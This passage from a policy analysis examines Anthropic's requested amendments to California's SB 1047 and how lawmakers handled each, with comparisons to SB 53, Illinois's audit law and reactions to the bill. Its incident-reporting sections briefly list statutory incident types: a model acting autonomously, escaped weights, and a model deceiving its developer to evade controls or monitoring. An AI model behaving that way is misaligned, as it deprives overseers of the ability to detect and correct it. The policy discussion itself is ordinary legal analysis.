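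Anthropic's best understanding was that the arrangement would not lead to unnecessary pre-harm enforcement. It thought that good implementation could produce clear standards and a healthy market for audits, but that poor implementation might distract auditors from the bill's core safety aims. Elsewhere in the letter, it named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. It therefore seems to have objected less to outside audits than to the state's influence over what auditors would look for.

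### Audits in later laws

The July 17 version of SB 53, the narrower California law of 2025, would have required audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). Lawmakers removed the requirement before they passed the bill in September. Developers covered by the final law must explain in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they do not have to hire an auditor.

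SB 53 did not create a Frontier Model Division either. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's main definitions, which the Legislature can adopt or ignore. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the bill's last major amendments. The company said it had carefully considered the lessons of SB 1047.

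Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly third-party audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in 2028, the same start year as in SB 1047's July text, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

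Lawmakers had amended the Illinois bill to clarify who could serve as an auditor and what an audit should include, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic. SB 1047 had left similar questions to the Government Operations Agency. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes a law built around a framework that each large developer writes, publishes and implements. An auditor can check much of a developer's compliance by comparing its conduct with its framework, which requires less judgment than deciding whether it took reasonable care.

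In September 2026, two more California bills on outside scrutiny of AI became law. AB 1405 started in 2025 as a proposal for the Government Operations Agency to run a public register of AI auditors, through which people could also report misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. That resembles the system of private regulators Anthropic had suggested to Newsom two years earlier.

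## Requests on cloud customers, whistleblowers, incident reports and other provisions

Anthropic also asked lawmakers to change several parts of SB 1047 that had little to do with what a safety plan should contain. In the July letter, Anthropic blamed much of the opposition to the bill on provisions that did not serve the bill's main safety aims. Most of these requests fail the test for scaling-policy logic, because Anthropic did not cite its experience with the RSP to support them and a document like the RSP could have satisfied the law without the changes.

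### Uniform pricing

The July text required developers that sold access to a covered model, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish a transparent, uniform price schedule. Prices could vary with quality and quantity, so bulk discounts would probably have been legal, but a company could not have quietly offered one customer a better price for the same service. The bill allowed cluster operators, but not developers, to give discounts to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

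A rule like this could protect start-ups from paying more than larger customers with greater bargaining power. It could also end special discounts for start-ups and make it easier for competitors to match one another's prices. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome because it sold access to Claude and bought computing power from cloud companies.

Lawmakers deleted the whole section in August. Calvin explained that start-ups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences, which was also one of Anthropic's two reasons.

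### Identity checks on cloud customers

Many AI developers rent computing power instead of owning it. The July text therefore gave duties to anyone who operated a "computing cluster", defined partly as a group of connected machines that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about 12 days to perform the 10^26 operations of a covered model. When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator had to:

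- collect the customer's identity, contact details, payment information and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat these checks before each use if the customer kept renting that much power;
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state on request;
- be able to shut down the customer's training runs and models promptly.

Anthropic asked lawmakers to delete these rules because they duplicated "existing federal requirements" and were outside the scope of developer safety. The claim about federal law was wrong at the time. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, was only a proposal. The department took comments until April 29 and expected companies to comply within a year of a final rule, which it had not issued when Anthropic wrote. Steptoe's *Commerce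 Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, a law firm's summary, noted that the proposal placed no immediate obligations on industry. ("IaaS" stands for infrastructure as a service, which includes rented computing power.)

The federal proposal would have overlapped with the California rules if it had taken effect, but the two had different targets:

| | SB 1047 | Federal proposal |
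|---|---|---|
| Whose information the provider collects | Customers using enough computing power to train a covered model | All account holders |
| Whose identity it verifies | The same large customers, at least if they return | Foreign customers and foreign owners of accounts |
| What it does about AI training | Assesses whether the customer plans to train a covered model | Reports foreign customers who train large models that could aid cyberattacks |
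| How it can stop a customer | Must be able to shut down the customer's training and models | May have to restrict some foreign accounts if the department orders it |

Both lists included payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, so a cloud company could have used much of the same paperwork for both. But the Department of Commerce was mainly concerned with foreign hackers. Under its proposal, a cloud company would not have had to verify a wholly American customer's identity or report that the customer was training a covered model.

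The proposal was also an uncertain substitute for state law because its AI reporting rules relied on an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Anthropic was right that these rules regulated cloud companies, not developers. However, a state cannot enforce safety duties against a developer it does not know about, and a cloud company may be the only outsider that notices a very large training run. The RSP does not address this question because it covers only Anthropic's own models.

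The final text kept the checks on cloud customers. It let operators accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's information, which reduced the intrusion on privacy. It also capped penalties at $10 million for a group of related violations. In the August letter, Anthropic listed the checks among the problems lawmakers had not addressed. SB 53 did not include them.

### Whistleblower protection

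The July text barred a developer from silencing or punishing an employee who reported concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was violating its safety duties or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protection covered reports of such a risk even if the model was not a covered model and the employer was not breaking any law.

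The bill counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisors who worked on dangerous capabilities. It also required developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who made a report monthly updates on what they had done about it, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors who were not implicated.

Anthropic supported whistleblower protection in principle but wanted the bill to protect only employees' reports of false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it. It worried that the broad wording could encourage "spurious" reports that leaked intellectual property or disrupted companies over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk. It said it did not intend to limit existing Labor Code protections.

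#### The case for broad protection

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of law, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53. However, an AI model can be dangerous without breaking any law.

Suppose an engineer finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company never promised to test for this, and it has followed its plan and described that plan honestly. The bill's July and final texts would have protected the engineer for warning the Attorney General, but the version Anthropic proposed would not have.

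Anthropic's request to narrow the whistleblower protection also fit poorly with its own proposal for pre-harm enforcement. It justified the change by saying that it still wanted the state to act early against false statements. But it also wanted early action against imminent catastrophic risks, which an employee may be the first to discover. If that employee feared being fired, the state might not learn of the danger in time.

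#### The worry about leaks

Anthropic had some reason to worry about leaks. A complaint to the state could contain trade secrets, such as details of how a company trains its models, and the July text allowed officials to publish a complaint if they thought this would serve the public interest. That provision did not require them to remove confidential information.

However, the bill protected reports to two state offices, not to journalists or competitors, and it required reasonable cause. The final text, amended in August, also reduced the danger by requiring officials who published a complaint to remove confidential information and anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety.

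Anthropic's concern about unrelated complaints applied more to the internal channel, which accepted good-faith reports about violations of "any other law". An employee could have used it to report a tax or wage problem. Investigating such reports would have taken time, but employees could have made them without sending anything outside the company.

#### Contractors

The July text applied many of the whistleblower rules to a developer's contractors and subcontractors. It required them to tell their own employees who worked on covered models about their rights and to provide their own internal reporting channels. Anthropic objected that the rules could apply to "anything from data labelers to food vendors" and might affect hundreds of thousands of contractors and their employees. It asked lawmakers to remove every reference to contractors from the whistleblower rules.

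The food vendor example was plausible because the July text's duty to provide an internal channel was not limited to contractors that worked on AI. Data labelers, by contrast, may read a model's answers every day and could notice dangerous behavior before the developer's own staff do.

The final text was a compromise. Contractors did not need their own channels or notices, and their employees who worked on covered models could use the developer's channel, but contractors still could not silence or punish employees who made protected reports. Calvin included this change in his overview of the August 15 amendments, so Anthropic slightly overstated its case when it wrote six days later that lawmakers had not addressed its concerns about whistleblowers.

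The whistleblower request is indirectly linked to the RSP. It would have made a company's own plan the main standard for which reports the bill protected, just as Anthropic wanted that plan to guide most enforcement before any harm occurred.

#### Whistleblowers under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its whistleblower rules are closer to Anthropic's request in whom they protect, but not in what they protect:

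| | Anthropic's request | Final text of SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Developers' direct employees | Employees of developers and contractors, including advisors who work on critical-harm risks | Developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | False statements about the plan; failure to follow it | Violations of safety duties; unreasonable risk of critical harm | Violations of the law; a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
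| Who can receive the report | Not specified | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition to SB 53. The law's new protections are narrower than Anthropic's request in one respect, because they cover only employees with responsibility for safety risks. A software engineer without that responsibility is still protected under older law when reporting a violation of law, but may not be protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

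Employees who do qualify have a strong position in court. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the text of SB 53, first requires an employee to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. The court may also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

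### The deadline for reporting safety incidents

Under the July text, a developer had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Frontier Model Division. The time started when the developer learned of the incident or had enough information to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Nobody had to have been harmed. An incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of these ways:

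- a covered model acted on its own rather than at a user's request;
- someone stole, leaked, misused or gained unauthorized access to the model's weights, or the weights escaped;
- an important technical or administrative control failed;
- someone used the model without authorization to cause or enable critical harm.

Anthropic asked for the deadline for reporting incidents to be 15 days instead of 72 hours. It argued from its experience of deploying models that a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract people responding to an incident than to help. Anthropic did not connect this experience to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

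The burden of a short deadline depends on how much a company has to report. The bill did not specify what a report should contain, so a brief first notice might have been enough. European data protection law also generally gives companies 72 hours to notify regulators of a personal data breach, and lets them supply missing details later. But deciding whether an AI incident "demonstrably" raises the risk of a catastrophe could be harder than confirming that someone stole customer records.

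Some incidents leave little time to respond. Someone who stole a model's weights could copy them within hours, and other developers might be vulnerable to the same attack. A report 15 days later could still help investigators but would probably be too late to stop the weights from spreading. The final text kept the 72-hour deadline.

SB 53 uses the 15-day reporting period Anthropic had requested, but a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule partly addresses the objection to 15 days and makes SB 53 stricter than SB 1047 in emergencies. Developers can also correct or add to an earlier report.

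However, SB 53 requires developers to report fewer kinds of incidents. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The only kind of incident a developer must report before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

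If a developer discovered on Monday morning that someone had stolen its most powerful model, and the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, SB 1047 would have required it to tell the state by Thursday morning. Under SB 53, it would have to report the theft only if someone died or was injured as a result. In this case, SB 53's narrower definition of a reportable incident matters more than its longer deadline.

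### The fine-tuning threshold

Under the July text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations counted as the developer of a new covered model, regardless of cost. Anthropic asked for a cost threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. It considered this more objective and predictable, and wanted the duties to fall on larger companies.

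The final text kept the computing threshold and added the $10 million minimum, which the cost of the fine-tuning also had to exceed.

Suppose a company spends $20 million fine-tuning a model that cost $500 million to train. Under Anthropic's request, the threshold would be $50 million, because 10 percent of $500 million is more than $10 million. The company would not have created a new covered model. Under the final text, it would have passed the dollar minimum, so the answer would depend on how much computing power it got for its money:

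| Price of 10^18 operations | Operations bought for $20 million | New covered model under the final text? |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| $0.50 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |

The answers would have been the same under the July text, because the new dollar minimum makes a difference only when 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million or less, or about 33 cents or less per 10^18 operations. The minimum would have become more useful to small companies as computing power got cheaper.

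Anthropic's threshold could also have been stricter than the final one. If the original model had cost $150 million, the threshold would have been $15 million, and the same $20 million project would have created a new covered model at either price.

The 10 percent rule was hard to apply because a company fine-tuning someone else's model might not know what the original cost. Developers often keep such figures private. The company would know its own spending and could compare that with a fixed minimum. Calvin noted another change that made the rules more predictable. A company would have become a developer only if it did the full amount of fine-tuning itself, so fine-tuning by earlier users of the same open-source model would not have counted.

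The bill's final text may have contained a drafting mistake. It counted a copy fine-tuned with computing power below the threshold as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, $1 million of fine-tuning would have produced neither a new covered model nor a derivative, so the original developer's duties for derivatives would not have applied. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, because cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

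The request has no clear connection to the RSP. Under a policy based on capabilities, the test would be whether fine-tuning had made the model more dangerous, not how much the fine-tuning cost relative to the original model.

### Military uses and the catch-all harm

Anthropic asked for two changes to the definition of critical harm. It wanted to exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives, and to delete the catch-all category of "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

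#### The catch-all category

Anthropic called the catch-all vague. A developer could not know in advance every kind of disaster a court might include, and the bill's penalties and ban on release depended on what counted. Requiring comparable severity limited the catch-all somewhat, but the bill did not define "mass casualties" either.

Deleting the catch-all category would have left some catastrophes out. Suppose terrorists use a model's engineering advice to blow up a dam and kill thousands of people. They have not used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or carried out a cyberattack, and the model has not acted with limited human oversight, so only the catch-all would clearly include the attack.

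The RSP described catastrophic risk by its scale and the model's role in causing it, rather than by a fixed list of disasters. An open-ended definition carries little legal risk in a company's own policy, but a law that punishes violations needs clearer limits. Anthropic's request is therefore understandable, though it did not follow from the RSP.

The final text of SB 1047 kept the catch-all unchanged, but SB 53 has no equivalent. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. The dam attack would probably fall outside that definition.

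#### Authorized government uses

Anthropic did not want companies to be liable for the government's authorized use of force. It acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree about military uses of AI but argued that this debate belonged with the federal government, which is responsible for defense and foreign policy. Anthropic did not cite its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Other parts of the definition reduced this danger. The bill defined critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have in California, so a cyberattack on a foreign power grid would not normally have counted. Harm from a model acting with limited oversight counted only if the same conduct by a person would have been a crime, which a lawful military operation usually would not be. The main remaining uncertainty came from the catch-all, so deleting it would have made a separate military exclusion less necessary.

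Lawmakers did not add the exclusion, but the final text has a narrower exception that was not in the July text. The developer's safety duties would not apply to a product or service to the extent that they "strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract with the developer.

A developer would not have had to publish its safety plan for a classified product if a contract required it to keep the plan secret. If the contract did not mention safety plans, the duties would probably have applied in full, even if the model was for military use. A sale through another defense company might not have qualified either, because the exception referred to a contract between the developer and a federal body. The developer would also have had to follow the rules for any use outside the contract, including releasing the same model to the public.

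SB 53 came much closer to what Anthropic had asked for. It excluded risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk and kept an exception for conflicting federal contracts. The exclusion covers civilian agencies as well as the military and intelligence services, but only if they act lawfully. Anthropic's wording would have required an operation to be in line with national security objectives but did not separately require it to be lawful.

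## How much was adopted and who brought it about

Anthropic's July letter made six main requests and nine minor ones. The table compares each with the bill's final text. A request counts as adopted if the final text did substantially what Anthropic asked, even if it also did more. It counts as partly adopted if lawmakers moved toward what Anthropic wanted but left out or altered a substantial part of the request. It counts as not adopted if the July rule stayed, or if the change did not achieve what Anthropic wanted.

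The last column shows whether each request passes the earlier test for scaling-policy logic, meaning that it grew out of the RSP. "Indirectly" marks a request that would have given a company's own plan more legal weight but doesn't fully pass the test.

| Request | Rank | Outcome | Scaling-policy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to three triggers | Main | Partly adopted | Yes |
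| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Main | Adopted | Indirectly |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let the Government Operations Agency only raise the thresholds | Main | Partly adopted | Yes, except on thresholds |
| Delete the uniform pricing rule | Main | Adopted | No |
| Delete the identity checks on cloud customers | Main | Not adopted | No |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report on the company's plan | Main | Not adopted | Indirectly |
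| Expect less precise and reproducible tests | Minor | Partly adopted | Yes |
| Remove any bar on external testing | Minor | Adopted | Yes |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Minor | Adopted | No |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations; delete the catch-all harm | Minor | Not adopted | No |
| Publish a redacted protocol in place of filing it; keep a copy for five years | Minor | Partly adopted | Yes, except on retention |
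| Drop contractors from the whistleblower rules | Minor | Partly adopted | No |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost | Minor | Partly adopted | No |
| Replace deletion of a model with full securing | Minor | Not adopted | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Minor | Not adopted | No |

Lawmakers adopted four of the 15 requests, partly adopted six and did not adopt five. They at least partly adopted all five requests that pass the test, compared with four of the eight that fail it.

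### The "halfway" claim

In its August letter, Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". A simple count supports this. If an adopted request scores one point and a partly adopted one scores half, Anthropic got 7 of 15 points, or 47 percent. On the six main requests alone, it got exactly half.

Two of the grades are debatable. Lawmakers stopped naming deletion as a remedy, but they did not adopt full securing. They also added an exception for duties that conflict with a federal contract, but they did not exclude military operations from the definition of critical harm. Grading both requests as partly adopted would raise the score to 8 out of 15 (53 percent), still about half.

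The count gives the pricing rule the same weight as pre-harm enforcement, which was more important. Anthropic's central demand was that the state not judge a safety plan's contents before a catastrophe. Someone who cares mostly about that principle would put the result closer to the July text, because the duty of reasonable care applied from the start and the Attorney General could go to court over it. The result would seem closer to Anthropic's version to someone who cares mostly about money, because a harmless breach no longer exposed a developer to a fine of 10 percent of its computing costs.

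Several changes also fell outside the range between the two versions, so "halfway" does not describe them. Lawmakers moved the start of the audits two years earlier, made the rules for auditors binding, and dropped the condition that a model must have caused harm or posed an imminent risk before a court could issue an order. Anthropic had asked for none of these changes, and each made the bill stricter than the July text.

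### What Wiener said

In an August 15 statement crediting Anthropic by name, Senator Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", though not everything the company had requested. He said he believed he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Crouse, 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). He also said the changes built on earlier ones he had made for open-source developers, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024).

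Wiener's crediting of Anthropic is good evidence that the company's letter influenced the bill, but it does not show which amendments resulted from the letter. Wiener also had a political reason to mention the company, which he called a world leader on both innovation and safety. Crediting it implied that a developer the bill would cover could accept the amended version.

In his overview for one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin attributed the same amendments to conversations with industry, academic and open-source stakeholders, and did not mention Anthropic or any other company. News coverage tended to give Anthropic more credit, as Crouse's headline did. A TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote* attributed several amendments to "Anthropic and other opponents", although Anthropic had offered conditional support and was not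 formally an opponent.

There is no sign that Anthropic had agreed to the new text in advance. On the day of the committee vote, it said only that it would review the language as it became available, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

### Which changes other people also wanted

At least six of Anthropic's 15 requests overlapped with what others wanted.

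Perjury is the clearest case. In June, before Anthropic wrote to the Legislature, more than 100 start-ups signed a letter from Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, warning that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that executives would have to swear to inherently imprecise judgments, such as the size of a future harm. It said lawyers would therefore tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the documents less informative. Removing the penalty of perjury reduced that pressure, though the new statement of compliance still covered much the same judgments.

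Andreessen Horowitz also objected to three other parts of the bill that Anthropic wanted to change:

- It considered the penalties "massive" and thought they went well beyond existing tort law.
- It complained that the Frontier Model Division could redefine covered models with too much discretion.
- It pointed out that the bill covered fine-tuned models whatever they cost to train.

The firm weakened its last point by counting models whose original training used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, when the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. But it was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

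The other two shared requests concerned pricing and testing. Calvin attributed the deletion of the pricing rule to start-ups and larger companies. As early as March, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to a duty to determine that a model was safe before training it (CalChamber, 2024). After the amendments, a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, listed perjury and "the timing of training" among the concerns that lawmakers had touched on. The quoted phrase probably refers to the decision to let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training.

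| | Adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six requests that others are known to have shared | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Nine requests known only from Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 5 |

All the requests that lawmakers rejected are in the second group. The numbers are small, and lobbyists make many of their arguments in private, so some of the nine may have had other supporters. Still, Anthropic seems to have done best when it asked for something that many people wanted.

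The provisions on deletion and fine-tuning show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic both disliked the reference to deleting models, and lawmakers removed it. Only Anthropic proposed fully securing models, and lawmakers did not adopt that. Both companies also wanted relief for companies that fine-tune models. Lawmakers added a minimum cost but not Anthropic's 10 percent rule.

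Influential people on both sides of the debate opposed the request to narrow whistleblower protection. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, strongly endorsed the protections in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California who opposed the bill, said they would support the protections too, so Wiener would have gained little by cutting them.

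### What Anthropic probably changed

Some details suggest that Anthropic influenced the amendments. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning matches the figure Anthropic proposed, and Andreessen Horowitz had not suggested a figure. The exemption for testing fixed a problem that Anthropic had described in its July letter, though a careful legislative lawyer could also have spotted it. The clause on the quality of a protocol is weaker evidence, because drafts had contained the idea since April.

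Other changes moved in a direction Anthropic supported but were not what it had requested. For example, lawmakers replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill, which Anthropic had not asked them to do. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the July text defined reasonable assurance only by what it was not, and that criticism may have mattered as much as Anthropic's.

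Anthropic's most distinctive contribution may have been a list of specific edits with an offer of support. Other large companies gave Senator Scott Wiener less that he could use to revise the bill. Kevin McKinley, a policy manager at Meta, told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". When OpenAI announced its opposition a week after the amendments, Wiener's office replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI's letter did not criticize a single provision. That was Wiener's characterization of an opponent's letter, but it shows why a company that proposed amendments could influence the text more than one that rejected the bill.

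The timing of the amendments does not separate Anthropic's influence from everyone else's. Start-ups complained about perjury in June, but the word was still in the July 3 text, and lawmakers removed it only after Anthropic sent its letter. Between the July 3 text and the version without the word, however, Wiener also heard from Andreessen Horowitz and Lofgren, and he was approaching a vote of the full Assembly. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. Most plausibly, broad opposition made concessions necessary, and Anthropic's letter helped determine which ones Wiener made and how he worded them.

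### The view that Anthropic had weakened the bill

De Castro e Silva, the critic quoted by ITPro, said that companies like Anthropic had played a significant role in "watering down" the rules and had shifted attention away from strict testing and oversight before release. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that the bill's framework was still intact but that Anthropic's changes had loosened legal liability.

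The charge fits the penalties well but the testing rules less so. Under the amended bill, most harmless breaches would no longer lead to fines and executives would no longer risk prosecution for perjury, but developers would still have to assess a model before releasing it and record the specific tests they used.

On August 7, before lawmakers amended the bill, four professors, including Bengio and Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in AI, warned that removing its basic measures would be a "historic mistake". They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation because it did not require a license or a government agency's permission to release a model, relied on companies to assess their own risks and did not impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault).

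They do not seem to have concluded that the August amendments did this. Crouse reported at the end of the month that Bengio and Hinton publicly supported the bill, and Bengio had defended it in an article on the day of the committee vote. Two former OpenAI employees also supported it and criticized OpenAI for resisting requirements they called "extremely light-touch". Their support shows only that they preferred the amended bill to no bill, and they may still have thought the amendments had drawbacks.

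### The view that the changes were mostly clarifications

The sponsors presented the amendments as improvements that kept developers accountable. Calvin wrote that the new condition for civil penalties "clarifies and narrows" liability while still protecting the public. He defended the changes to court orders and the standard of care in similar terms. The amendments also added requirements to publish protocols and audit reports, and penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresent their findings. After the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office called the bill a "light touch" measure that put into law commitments the largest companies had already made.

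Lofgren and Eshoo, who opposed the bill, acknowledged that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, and they welcomed the public reporting requirements. Other opponents found the new wording no clearer than the old. Dane Grace, who works for the cybersecurity company Brinqa, asked in SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* who would evaluate reasonable care. Under the bill, auditors would form a view first, and a court would ultimately decide.

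"Clarification" fairly describes the rule on fine-tuning by earlier users, which settled who would count as a developer, and the exemption for testing, but not the new limit on fines. That limit changed what the state could collect for the same conduct, and the court orders, audits and publication duties only partly made up for it.

### The view that the bill was still unacceptable

Many opponents thought the amendments failed to address the bill's main problems. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called them "window dressing", according to SC Media. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that they were "more about optics than substance". He thought they might appease a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers.

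Wald had a point about open-source models. The $10 million minimum helped people who adapt a model, but the company that released it still had to take reasonable care over what others might do with copies it could not control. Lofgren and Eshoo feared that this would push developers toward keeping their models closed, making them harder to study and leaving small firms with less to build on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) about small businesses that rely on open-source models to compete with larger companies.

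Lofgren and Eshoo also agreed with Anthropic that nobody yet knew how to measure AI safety reliably. Anthropic concluded that the law should let companies choose their methods and hold them liable for the results, while Lofgren and Eshoo concluded that there was no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. They preferred to prevent AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues replied to such arguments that Congress was gridlocked and that some of the risks could emerge within years.

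People also disagreed about how far California's law could reach. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that developers could release a dangerous open model in another state and Californians would still get it over the internet. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that the bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the July text required no connection to California and argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states.

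None of Anthropic's 15 requests dealt with state authority over AI or would have exempted open-source developers from responsibility for modified copies of their models. Even if lawmakers had adopted every request, these opponents would still have had most of their original reasons to object. The newsletter From the New World compared the amended bill to "nuking" Silicon Valley twice instead of three times, and said the changes should have come in April if Wiener had really wanted to improve the bill.

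In July, Anthropic hoped that removing provisions not central to safety would broaden support for the bill. Lawmakers then removed the pricing rule, the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, but the trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed, and OpenAI publicly joined them. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk endorsed the bill shortly before the Assembly vote, calling it a "tough call". He attributed his support to his long-standing belief in regulating AI rather than to the amendments.

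## The August letter's judgment and the governor's veto

Amodei sent Newsom a letter listing the bill's advantages and drawbacks and giving Anthropic's view of how they balanced, but he did not endorse the bill. Musk endorsed it a few days later. Newsom vetoed the bill 39 days after the date of Amodei's letter, for reasons that had little to do with the points Anthropic had negotiated.

### How Anthropic weighed the bill

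In its August letter, Anthropic considered it a major improvement to require companies to adopt safety plans and be honest about them. Some developers still had no plan, others had been vague about theirs, and Anthropic wrote that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. This overstated the bill's effect, because the bill added a duty to publish safety plans but banned only false statements that already violated another state law.

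Anthropic also expected the bill to deter harm by clarifying the standard of care. It reasoned that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, and that they would have an incentive to write effective protocols because their liability would depend partly on the protocols' quality. This link between liability and protocol quality was the closest the amended bill came to the core of the July proposal. But the final text's four factors for judging reasonable care did not directly govern victims' lawsuits, so the link was weaker than Anthropic described.

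The third benefit was investment in safety research. In July, Anthropic had argued that the science was too young for the state to dictate what plans contained. In August, it added that the science needed funding, and that the bill would push companies to spend on reducing risk as well as on making models more powerful. A company that expects a court to read its protocol after a disaster has a reason to work out early which dangers its models might create. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Anthropic later credited the RSP with pushing it to build better safeguards, but a company that took the risks less seriously could have copied other developers' tests without developing any of its own.

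Anthropic weighed these benefits against the bill's drawbacks. The state would have influence over auditors, courts could issue orders before any harm occurred, and Anthropic's requests on cloud customers, incident reports and whistleblowers had not been met. It thought companies like itself could probably bear the bill's burden, and its earlier worries about innovation were "greatly reduced". It expected the remaining problems to be manageable if the executive branch showed restraint and did not use the bill for unrelated goals.

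Newsom could not have guaranteed that restraint. The Government Operations Agency answered to him, but Californians separately elect the Attorney General, who would have sued to enforce the bill.

Anthropic did not put numbers on any of this. Its estimate of the benefits depended heavily on its forecast that serious misuse of AI could come in as little as one to three years. Someone who thought the danger was decades away could have agreed with Anthropic about every clause of the bill and still concluded that its burdens outweighed its benefits.

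### Whether the letter was an endorsement

The July letter's subject line included the words "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", while the August letter's gave only the bill's number and author. Amodei did not write that Anthropic supported SB 1047 or ask Newsom to sign it. He discussed how the state should behave if the bill became law, then offered general principles that he hoped would be useful whether or not it did. The next day, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom directly, "we urge you to veto it".

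Reporters nonetheless treated the letter as backing. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had "announced its support", though with reservations. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* listed Anthropic and Musk as cautious supporters. This reading is understandable, because if a bill's benefits probably outweigh its costs, passing it is probably better than not passing it, and Newsom had only those two choices.

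But formal support is more than a favorable opinion, because it lets a bill's sponsors count an organization on their side and usually implies that the organization wants the governor to sign. Anthropic withheld formal support, so its August letter is probably best described as a favorable assessment without a formal position.

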